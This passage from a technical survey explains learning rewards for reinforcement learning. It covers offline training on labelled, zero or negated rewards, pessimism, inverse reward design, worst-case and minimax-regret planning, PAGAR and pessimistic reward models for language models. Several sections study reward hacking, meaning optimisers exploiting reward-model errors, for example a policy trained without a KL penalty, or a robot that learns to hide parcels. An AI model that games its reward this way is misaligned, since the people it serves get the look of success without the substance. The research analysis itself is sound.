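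Policies that only copied the successful episodes scored between a third and two thirds as high as policies trained offline on the true reward. The refined time-guided reward was among the best methods on all four tasks, and its results were close to the true reward's on several. Refinement hardly changed the best policies but improved the weaker ones, so the choice of settings mattered less.

With labels on single timesteps, a reward model trained only on the labelled episodes sometimes did no better than copying. When the reward model was also trained on the unlabelled episodes, with every timestep in them labelled as a failure, the policies did almost as well as those trained with the true reward. Using eight times as many labels barely changed this method's results. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that timestep labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes, but help when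 there are only 20 to 50.

These figures leave out the validation episodes, which the researchers used to choose t₀ and other settings. Every task had more validation episodes than training episodes with timestep labels.

The researchers also checked whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy. They scored each model on the validation episodes by its *precision*, the share of timesteps marked as successes that were successes, and by two measures that also account for the successes it missed. All three measures correlated with the policy's return. Very high scores reliably meant a good policy, but some models with low scores also produced good policies, especially on the insertion task. The scores were useful for choosing a model but not sufficient to identify the best one in advance.

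### Copying selected actions or searching for better ones

This tolerance depends on the algorithm. Konyushkova and colleagues trained their policies with *critic-regularised regression* (CRR), which partly imitates the data. A second network, the critic, estimates the value Q of each action from the rewards. In its simplest form, CRR copies the recorded action a in state s only if

Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′)

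where a′ is an action sampled from the current policy. Reward errors can therefore change which recorded actions the policy copies, but they can't give it an action to copy that nobody recorded. D4PG, the algorithm they compared it with, instead moves the policy towards whatever action the critic values most. If the learned reward overrates a pose that hides an object from the camera, D4PG can move towards that pose even if it never occurs in the data.

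With one of the learned rewards, CRR stayed close to its true-reward performance on all four tasks, while D4PG learned nothing useful. Konyushkova and colleagues offer imitation as an intuitive explanation that needs further study. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because D4PG also did worse than CRR with the true reward, reaching reasonable scores on only two tasks.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* reports the same pattern. Its method, ORIL, uses the positive–unlabelled correction to train a reward model to tell demonstrations from unlabelled episodes, then runs CRR with the learned reward. On the banana task, ORIL had an average return of 257, compared with 300 for CRR with the true reward and 129 for copying the demonstrations. Replacing CRR with D4PG and the reward model with GAIL's discriminator gave returns close to zero.

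### Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero

A developer with few reward labels may not need a reward model. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) kept the true rewards on the labelled data and gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero.

This can work because all rewards shrink by the same factor, leaving the best policy unchanged, if the same share of every action's records is labelled. For example, if 10% are labelled and the rest count as zero, an action with a true reward of 1 averages 0.1, and one with a true reward of 0.5 averages 0.05. The method can fail when the labelled share varies between actions. If 5% of the first action's records are labelled but 50% of the second's are, the averages become 0.05 and 0.25, and the agent prefers the worse action.

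Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's true return is at least

return of the recorded behaviour − reward bias − sampling error + improvement

The sampling error comes from having too few records, and the improvement is what offline training gains over the recorded behaviour. The reward bias is

1/(1 − γ) × Σ (d(s, a) − dπ(s, a)) × (1 − f(s, a)) × R(s, a)

Here d and dπ are the shares of time spent on action a in state s in the data and under the new policy, f is the labelled share of those records, and R is the true reward. More data reduce the sampling error, which grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), whereas the reward bias grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100, so in long tasks the extra data can help more than correct labels.

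The formula also suggests why zeros can beat a learned reward. A zero never overrates an action, so the policy has no overestimate to exploit.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. On this benchmark, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. The "selected steps" method also gives unlabelled steps a reward of zero, but keeps only those whose pessimistic value estimates are high.

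| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros | Zeros, selected steps | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
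| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero rewards helped in five of the seven cases. They hurt in the second row, but true rewards gave almost the same score there, so the problem was the added data rather than the labels. In the fourth row, the zero rewards caused the harm. The largest gains came from adding expert behaviour, which a pessimistic algorithm tends to copy regardless of its labels.

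On four simulated tasks with doors and drawers, the average success rate was 33% with labelled data only, 41% with a learned reward, 56% with zero rewards assigned to the unlabelled data, and 71% with zeros on selected steps. True rewards on all the data gave 59%. About 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task, so the zeros were not simply correct labels for failures.

ORIL's results seem to contradict this, because its learned reward beat fixed labels. On the sliding task, ORIL had a return of 214, compared with 58 for a method that gave every demonstration step a reward of 1 and every other step 0. But those fixed labels also rewarded the steps before the arm had succeeded, whereas Yu and colleagues had true rewards for their labelled data. The two experiments also used different offline algorithms.

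Later work still uses the method but finds that its effect varies. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its standard way to train on partly labelled data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that zeros disturbed training much more with two algorithms than with a third. The two build each value estimate on estimates for later steps, so errors can compound, while the third gives more weight to actions with above-average returns.

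### Good policies from zero or negated rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in the data with zeros, random numbers or the true reward with its sign reversed. Many of the resulting policies still performed well. They attribute this to pessimism, which gives the agent a "survival instinct", an incentive to stay in situations that the data cover.

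For example, the delivery robot reaches a fork where it can drive along a corridor indefinitely, for a true reward of 0.5 per step, or drive down some stairs, for a reward of −1. The discount factor is 0.9. When the robot fell in the past, the operator stopped recording. The pessimistic agent assumes a reward of −1 per step after the record ends, which is worth −10 at that point, or −9 one step earlier.

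| Reward labels | Corridor | Stairs, if recording stops at the fall | Stairs, if recording continues at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | −1 − 9 = −10 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 |
| Negated | −5 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 1 |

If recording stops at the fall, the agent chooses the corridor under all three rewards. With less pessimism, such as an assumed reward of −0.3 per step, the stairs would be worth 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 under the negated reward, and the agent would choose them. In the last column, the log also contains hours of the robot lying at the bottom with a reward of zero. The data now cover what follows the fall, so the agent is indifferent under the zero reward and drives down the stairs under the negated one.

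Li and colleagues prove the general result in two steps. First, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the labelled reward, subject to the constraint that the policy stays within the data. Second, if the data have a *positive bias*, every policy that nearly solves this constrained problem also has a nearly optimal true return, whichever of the wrong rewards it was trained on, so the agent's regret is small. The proof also requires the data to cover everything the best policy would do.

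Expert data have such a bias, because the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert. Another source is *length bias*, where longer recordings show better behaviour because failures end a recording early. This helps with the hopper and the two-legged walker, whose recordings end when they fall. The half-cheetah, a running robot, has no length bias because every recording lasts 1,000 steps.

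The table gives results for ATAC, one of the five algorithms they tested. "Replay" data come from many stages of a policy's training.

| Data | Average score in the data | Copying the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
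| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, agents trained on wrong rewards scored about twice the average in their data, so they did more than imitate it. The true reward made a large difference with the varied replay data, which contain more ways to stay upright. In the last row, training on wrong rewards gave worse results than imitating the data.

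Li and colleagues also measured the bias by dividing the best possible return by how far the worst of the three wrong-reward results fell below it. If the best return is 100, this gives about 12 for the first row and 1.7 for the last.

Two details of the experiments make the tolerance for wrong rewards look greater than a developer could expect. The researchers tuned the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward by comparing the policies' true scores, which requires knowing the true reward. They also removed falls from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards, because training could otherwise treat a fall as a state the agent could remain in.

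The second change, removing the falls, had large effects of its own. On hopper data from random behaviour, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zeros, but removing the falls raised its score with the true reward to 18.8. On the medium walker data, CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zeros. It scored 2.1 with the true reward and no falls, so the missing falls, rather than the wrong rewards, account for the drop.

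The theory also implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will be safe whatever its reward. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated driving and navigation. ATAC still exceeded the safety limit on seven of them, so safety was far from guaranteed in practice, though the result was comparable to those of the best specialised methods.

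### Where the protection ends

Pessimism protects against errors about behaviour the data don't cover, but it doesn't correct confident errors about behaviour they do cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a systematic bias in value estimates doesn't show up as uncertainty in well-covered regions, so pessimism can't detect it. The same is true of rewards. An offline agent trained with Robometer's scores on a log that includes wrong-drawer attempts could learn to open the wrong drawer more often while staying within the behaviour the log covers. In the regret bound from the previous section, staying close to the data limits the coverage factor but leaves the error variance unchanged.

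If the recorded behaviour is mostly bad, a good reward can help the agent choose the better parts. In one test of ORIL, the researchers doubled the unlabelled data by adding episodes from poor policies. On a walking task, the score of an agent that copied all the data fell by 37%, while ORIL's stayed the same, but on a humanoid running task ORIL's score fell by 27%. Li and colleagues warn that data can also have a negative bias, in which case even the right reward leads to the wrong behaviour. They add that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct social biases recorded in it. Correcting a wrong reward may also have little effect on an agent that was insensitive to the error.

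New environments are a harder problem, because pessimism restricts the agent to actions that worked under the old conditions. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the dynamics, rewards or task may change after the data were collected, so the best recorded actions may no longer be the best available. If builders put stairs in the delivery robot's corridor, staying in the corridor is no longer safe. To use the learned reward in a new environment, a developer needs separate evidence that it is right, such as the relearning test of McKinney and colleagues.

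The same paper notes that the quality of the recorded behaviour effectively limits how far offline training can improve on it. The hopper agents did better than the average in their data because the data already contained long, successful runs, or pieces of them. To find a technique that nobody has recorded, an agent has to go beyond the data, where its performance depends on the reward again. More varied data would raise the limit, and *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that offline training can't be guaranteed to learn efficiently without enough coverage. But the replay results show that variety also makes the agent more sensitive to reward errors.

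Developers often train a policy offline and then let it keep learning from its own behaviour. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more cautious offline training can make the second stage worse. They trained a language model offline with three strengths of penalty for moving away from its starting point, then optimised each version against a learned reward. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose with the offline penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. This is weak evidence, because three results fall in rising order by chance one time in six, and the penalty in the second stage varied too. They attribute the effect to less varied answers, but their measure of variety was nearly identical for all three versions before the second stage.

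A developer with a simulator can check whether an offline agent uses its reward by also training on wrong rewards and comparing the results, as Li and colleagues recommend. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports results for both the true reward and all-zero rewards on every task, and notes that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward when trained on purely expert data. If a learned reward does no better than zeros, the agent's success is no evidence that the reward is right. Konyushkova and colleagues didn't run this exact comparison, but CRR with crude fixed labels did worse than copying on the insertion and sliding tasks. The good results therefore depended on what the reward model had learned, at least on those two tasks.

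## Planning cautiously under uncertainty about the reward

Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour protects an offline agent only while its environment stays the same. An agent can also be cautious about the reward itself. It keeps a range of rewards that fit the labels, rather than optimising just one, and avoids actions that score badly under any of them. This can help in a new environment if one of the candidates is close enough to the true reward and caution doesn't stop the agent from completing its task.

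### A hand-written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that engineers write by hand. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward formula on maps of dirt and grass but doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. The formula therefore has no sensible penalty for lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive in.

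Inverse reward design treats such a formula, called a *proxy reward*, as evidence of the reward its designer intended. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well under the true reward.

Rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Let φ̃ be the expected feature totals of a robot that optimises the proxy w̃ in the training environment. If the true weights are w, that behaviour is worth w·φ̃, and the probability that the designer writes this proxy is

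P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

This is the Boltzmann rule with proxies in place of actions, so β measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Multiplying by a prior P(w) gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map offers a route over 6 dirt cells and a shortcut over 4 grass cells. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1, and the learner must infer whether the penalty for each grass cell is 1 or 3. To keep the calculation short, assume there are only two possible proxies, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. The engineer writes the first, and β = 1.

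| True cost of grass | Value of dirt route | Value of shortcut | Probability of writing the "dirt" proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 12% |
| 3 | −6 | −12 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²) = 99.8% |

If both costs were equally likely beforehand, the probability that grass costs 3 is now 89%.

By the same calculation, the robot learns nothing from the number the proxy gives to lava, whatever that number is. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in every term, including the terms of Z. The likelihood is therefore the same for all lava weights, and the posterior on that weight equals the prior.

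### Why the posterior is hard to compute

In the grass example, the dirt route is worth −6 under both hypotheses, so all the evidence comes from Z(w), which accounts for what the designer could have written instead. Z(w) differs between candidates, so a sampling program has to include it, unlike the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is the same for every candidate and can be left out.

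Real weights are continuous, so there are infinitely many alternative proxies, and a program has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour that each would produce. Statisticians call a likelihood like this *doubly intractable*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations:

- **Sampled proxies.** The program draws a finite set of proxies, plans for each one and adds up their terms. Including the candidate w itself in the set improved the results.
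- **Imaginary demonstrations.** The program replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible trajectories. This turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃. More trust in the designer then means more imaginary demonstrations.

Both still require the program to plan explicitly, which limits the method to small problems. Computation remains an obstacle for Bayesian reward learning in general. *Mavrl* (2026), which combines several kinds of human feedback, describes exact inference as generally intractable and uses a learned approximation.

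### Averaging over rewards ignores the danger

The robot now arrives on a map with lava. Suppose its prior, and therefore its posterior, gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The short route has 2 lava cells and 4 dirt cells, and a detour has 10 dirt cells.

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +10 | +16 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
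| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

An agent that maximises expected reward takes the short route through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel. A literal robot with a lava weight of 0 would do the same, so the agent's accurate picture of its own uncertainty doesn't protect it. For any reward that is linear in its weights, averaging over the posterior is equivalent to planning with a single reward, the posterior mean.

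*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) plans with the mean reward and notes that this ignores uncertainty. Reward designers write a separate proxy reward for each of several environments, and the program multiplies the likelihoods of the proxies. If one environment contains lava, its proxy provides evidence about lava, which makes the mean more informative. Features missing from all the environments keep their prior mean.

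Sources of reward information sometimes conflict. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) simulates demonstrations that each follow one of two rewards at random, then uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find rewards that explain the mixture. An agent that optimises any reward in the resulting posterior can expect at least as much true return as it would get by optimising the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee offers little protection against a hazard that neither original reward accounts for.

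### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the trajectory ξ with the best worst-case score:

maximise over ξ: min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

In the table, this rule prefers the detour, whose worst case is −10, to the short route, whose worst case is −24.

They also tried a version that takes the minimum separately at every step. Suppose one sampled reward gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives lava +10 and ice −10. A route with one cell of each has a worst case of 0 if the same reward applies throughout, but −20 if the worst reward can change at each step. The per-step version is more conservative, and it was substantially more robust in their tests.

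They suspect that the advantage comes from working with a limited sample. If a map has five new terrains, each with the three possible weights above, the chance that 20 samples include one that gives −10 to all five is only about 8%. The step-by-step version needs only one sample that gives −10 to any particular terrain, and the chance of having one is above 99.9%.

A planner that maximises worst-case expected reward may have to randomise. Suppose one of two bridges is worth 10 and the other −10, and the agent can't tell which is which. Either fixed choice has a worst case of −10, but a coin toss has an expected reward of 0 whichever bridge is the good one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if the dynamics are known and the set of rewards is closed and bounded, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal in this sense, though it may be randomised. The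 coin toss improves only the average outcome, since the agent still takes the bad bridge in half of all runs.

The more serious problem is that the worst case depends on where each reward places its zero, which is usually arbitrary. In this example, a robot can take a ramp or a lift, and two rewards fit the data:

| | Ramp | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 5 | 3 |
| Reward B | 1 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 |
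| Reward B with 10 added | 11 | 12 |
| New worst case | 5 | 3 |

Adding 10 to both entries of reward B leaves the lift ranked above the ramp under B, but it switches the cautious decision from the lift to the ramp. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out an extreme case in which an action's features are all zero. The action then scores 0 under every candidate reward, so the planner will choose it unless the alternative scores higher under every candidate.

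They solve this by subtracting a reference score from each candidate. If the reference is the starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot falls back on what it would have done there. They also tried a reference based on all the trajectories available on the map. The training reference worked best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, so the designer has to decide what the robot should do when it is uncertain.

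### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared cautious robots with one that optimised the proxy literally. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | How lava can mislead a literal robot |
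|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The correct terrain type, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed in training | One sensor reads lava as the target, the other as grass |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain | A formula fitted to the other terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
| Classifier | A program's guess of dirt, grass or target | The program has to put lava in one of these classes |

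In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxy at random. In the other two, they valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. For the raw observations, they fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains.

The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one in both of the simpler conditions, and the results were similar in the third, which used raw observations. The third result is the most encouraging, because neither the designer nor the robot had a feature called "lava". Unfamiliar readings were enough to make the robots cautious, because rewards that penalise those readings fit the training behaviour as well as rewards that don't.

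All the robots did much worse with the classifier. A single lava cell that looks like the target is enough to attract a literal robot. If the classifier mistook lava for the target a third of the time, a map with 10 lava cells would contain at least one such cell 98% of the time. The cautious robots also had a harder inference problem, because the classifier's output isn't a linear function of the raw observations.

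No robot combined the posterior with ordinary averaging, so the experiments don't separate the effect of inference from the effect of caution. Also, no person designed a proxy in the way the likelihood assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave human studies and the case of designers who make systematic mistakes to future work.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, applied the idea to learning from demonstrations, using a ground robot simulated in three dimensions. They compute a posterior over the weight of each terrain and use its entropy to measure uncertainty. They then fix one cautious set of weights before deploying the robot, which takes less computation than planning with many rewards while it moves. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios and took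 less risk than with related methods in all three. The approach treats rarely visited terrain as uncertain, so it may also avoid good ground that the demonstrators had no reason to cross.

### Missed opportunities and invisible hazards

A worst-case planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that would help, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. If the unfamiliar cells in the table were worth +10 each, the detour would reduce the robot's total reward by 26. On a map where every route crosses something new, a robot that measures rewards against its starting state may never set off.

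Asking a person can avoid this loss. Suppose the robot proposes the short route and a person who knows the lava's true weight can veto it. The robot then takes the detour if the weight is −10 and the short route otherwise. Its average is about 0.7 ((−10 − 4 + 16) / 3), compared with −4 for the best choice it could make alone. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that an uncertain robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational person stop it. The result depends on the person's judgement, and the thesis notes that a driverless car shouldn't offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method to choosing questions for the designer.

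Caution and questions don't help if the robot can't perceive the hazard. Suppose its camera registers lava as dirt. The short route then appears to be 6 dirt cells, worth −6 under every candidate reward, so even the most cautious planner prefers it to the detour at −10. The robot isn't uncertain, so it has no reason to ask either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a milder case where the robot sees only the colour values of each cell. Lava would look different from dirt, but probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would represent the true reward.

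Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about will continue to take bad actions with positive probability, however many of the person's orders it observes.

### Training against the least favourable reward

The agent can avoid the zero-point problem by judging each option by its regret under every candidate reward instead of its return, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the regret. The ramp has a regret of 0 under reward A and 1 under reward B, and the lift has regrets of 2 and 0. The ramp has the smaller worst-case regret, so it is the better choice regardless of where each reward's zero is set. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) calls a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret a *minimax-regret policy*.

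The rule still depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying reward B by 10 would raise the ramp's largest regret to 10 and make the lift the better choice. The rule is also harder to compute. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that minimising worst-case regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every such problem, although a short list of candidates is easy to handle.

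Minimising worst-case regret can also lead a planner into danger. On the map with lava, the short route has a regret of 14 if the lava weight is −10, and the detour has a regret of 26 if it is +10. The planner therefore takes the short route through the lava, which has the lower worst-case regret. If it can randomise, it takes that route 65% of the time, which reduces the worst-case expected regret to 9.1. The rule gives a missed gain the same weight as a fatal accident of the same size, so any protection has to come from the choice of candidate rewards.

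*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) uses demonstrations to choose which rewards to consider. Its method, PAGAR (protagonist antagonist guided adversarial reward), keeps every reward under which the expert does nearly as well as the best policy. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over that set.

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) illustrates the benefit with an agent that has five steps and can stay in its starting state or move permanently to a second one. The expert moves at once. One candidate reward gives 4 per step in both states, and another gives 0 per step in the first state and 5 in the second. The expert earns the maximum possible, 20, under both rewards, so IRL could return either. If it returns the constant reward, every policy is optimal, including never moving. The minimax-regret policy moves at once, because only that behaviour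 has no regret under either reward.

PAGAR can find an acceptable policy even if its set of candidate rewards doesn't include the exact true reward. Zhou and Li define a task by which policies are acceptable, and call a reward *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Suppose the set contains an aligned reward under which the best policy scores 10 and no unacceptable policy scores above 4. If some policy has a regret of at most 3 under every candidate, the minimax-regret policy does too. It then scores at least 7 under the aligned reward, so it must be acceptable.

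The theorems generalise this argument and require the same two conditions: the set must contain an aligned reward, and one policy must do fairly well under all the candidates, including the misaligned ones. Zhou and Li argue that the expert's own policy should meet the second condition, and that the method best suits tasks with a clear success or failure. But they warn that there may be no policy that does well if the set contains both a reward and its negative. The lava weights of −10 and +10 create a similar conflict, and demonstrations on lava-free maps can't rule out either.

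The designer must also choose the expert's permitted shortfall, which determines the size of the set. If the shortfall is too small, PAGAR reduces to ordinary IRL, and if it is too large, almost every reward qualifies. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small limit and adjusting it according to results. Choosing the limit therefore requires an independent way to tell whether the agent is succeeding, as does choosing the assumed share of successes in positive–unlabelled learning.

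In practice, PAGAR trains two policies and a reward network, and repeats four steps:

1. Record the behaviour of both policies.
2. Train the *antagonist* to maximise the current reward, so that it approximates the best policy for that reward.
3. Train the *protagonist*, the policy that the user will keep, on the same reward, using both sets of recordings.
4. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the reward no longer fits the demonstrations well enough.

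In the most relevant test, Zhou and Li recorded 10 demonstrations in one simulated maze, then trained agents in three different mazes without new demonstrations. The agents could see only a small area in front of them. PAGAR outperformed GAIL and two other imitation methods. In the original maze, it also learned from fewer steps of experience than GAIL.

Another experiment added PAGAR to RECOIL, an offline imitation method, using expert demonstrations and a large set of random behaviour. The scores are averages over four runs, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

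| Simulated robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 ± 2.7 | 111.2 ± 0.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.8 ± 17.6 | 92.9 ± 0.1 |
| Walker | 108.4 ± 0.0 | 108.4 ± 0.1 |
| Ant | 113.3 ± 2.8 | 121.0 ± 5.9 |

The largest gain is on the half-cheetah, where RECOIL's results varied most between runs. These robots were tested in the environment where the expert had acted, so the scores are better evidence of stable learning than of protection from a wrong reward. The theorems also assume an exact minimax-regret policy, which the four steps only approximate.

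### Pessimistic reward models for language models

The usual KL penalty holds a language model near its starting point even if the reward is accurate further away. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution into the reward model instead. Their method, PET, looks for the reward r that solves

min over r, max over π: [V(π, r) − V(π₀, r)] + β L(r)

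V(π, r) is the average score that r gives to the answers of policy π, π₀ is a fixed reference policy, and L(r) is the error of r in predicting people's comparisons. The policy is chosen to score well, and the reward model is chosen to score that policy as low as possible without contradicting the comparisons. Only the difference in score from the reference policy counts, so adding a constant to the reward has no effect, which avoids the zero-point problem.

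Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using *best-of-n sampling* as the policy: a fixed language model writes n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Among all the policies of this kind, the one that selects by r scores highest under r, so the inner maximisation needs no training. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

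1. Generate 64 answers to each question in a batch and select the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Measure how far its score exceeds that of the reference policy's answer, and how well the model predicts the human comparisons.
3. Adjust the reward model to reduce the excess while still predicting the comparisons.

Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model overrates answer C, which nobody has judged. Lowering C's score doesn't increase the prediction error, but lowering A's score below B's does. PET therefore corrects C's score and leaves A's largely unchanged.

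Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the selected answers have a true reward close to that of any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The gap is at most

K × (C² + 1) / √N

Here N is the number of comparisons, C measures how well they cover the other policy, and K depends on the range and variety of the possible rewards. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The bound is loose because K includes a factor of about 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5.

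PET was tested on summarising posts, with Pythia 1B as both policy and reward model. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. The pessimistic reward raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with best-of-64 sampling, and from 34.2% to 36.8% with best-of-128.

They then trained policies by reinforcement learning on each reward, with and without the KL penalty:

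| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, optimising the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while the policy trained on the pessimistic reward still wrote good summaries after moving far from its starting point. This is good evidence that PET removed errors the optimiser would otherwise have exploited. But the best result is only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a KL penalty. Against six other methods, the PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons.

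The advantage was clearer on a task where the true reward was known. Policies had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the same program labelled the training comparisons and scored the policies. PET reached 98.3%, and DPO, the next best method, reached 95.0%. The theorem covers only best-of-n sampling, so the support for reinforcement learning comes from these experiments, which used small models and two tasks.

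Like inverse reward design and PAGAR, PET depends on its set of candidate rewards. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly and that people's comparisons follow the true reward with Boltzmann noise. If raters consistently favour long answers, every reward that predicts their choices well, including the least favourable candidate, will have the same bias.

Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret for learners whose set of rewards doesn't include the true one. For any amount of data, there are problems on which every method has some expected regret. In the problems they construct, the best reward in the set is wrong only about certain answers, which appear less often in the labelled data as coverage worsens.

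## Choosing which labels to collect

Cautious planning limits the harm from an uncertain reward, but reducing the uncertainty requires new evidence. When people can supply only a few more labels, a developer has to decide which ones would lower the risk most.

The developer could choose labels that reduce uncertainty about the reward, settle how the agent should behave, or expose errors an optimiser would exploit. These goals often call for different labels. Suppose a delivery robot is very unsure how its owner values a room it can't enter, slightly unsure whether the owner prefers the ramp or the lift, and wrongly certain that a parcel hidden behind a bin counts as delivered. A label about the room would remove the most uncertainty but change nothing the robot does. A label about the ramp could change its route every day. Only a label on a hidden parcel would stop training from teaching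 the robot to hide parcels, and a program that picks labels by uncertainty won't request it, because the robot is already certain about that case.

### Asking a designer to compare rewards

Inverse reward design learns only from the reward formula that a designer settles on. *Active Inverse Reward Design* replaces this single choice with a series of questions. For each question, the designer compares the behaviour that a small set of formulas produces in the training environment and picks the best formula.

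The paper's example is a program that books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Suppose three flights are on offer:

| Flight | Price | Stops | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | 0 | Yes | $10 |
| B | $6 | 1 | Yes | $14 |
| C | $8 | 1 | No | $13 |

Alice writes a formula that counts the price and a $5 penalty per stop. The program correctly books flight A, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. Nobody can tell from her formula whether she minds them, because A is the best flight either way.

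The active version might ask Alice to choose between two formulas that both ignore stops. The first counts only the price, so the program would book B. The second adds a $3 penalty for flying overnight, so the program would book C. Both bookings are worse than A, but if she prefers C, the program learns that she would pay more than $2 to avoid an overnight flight.

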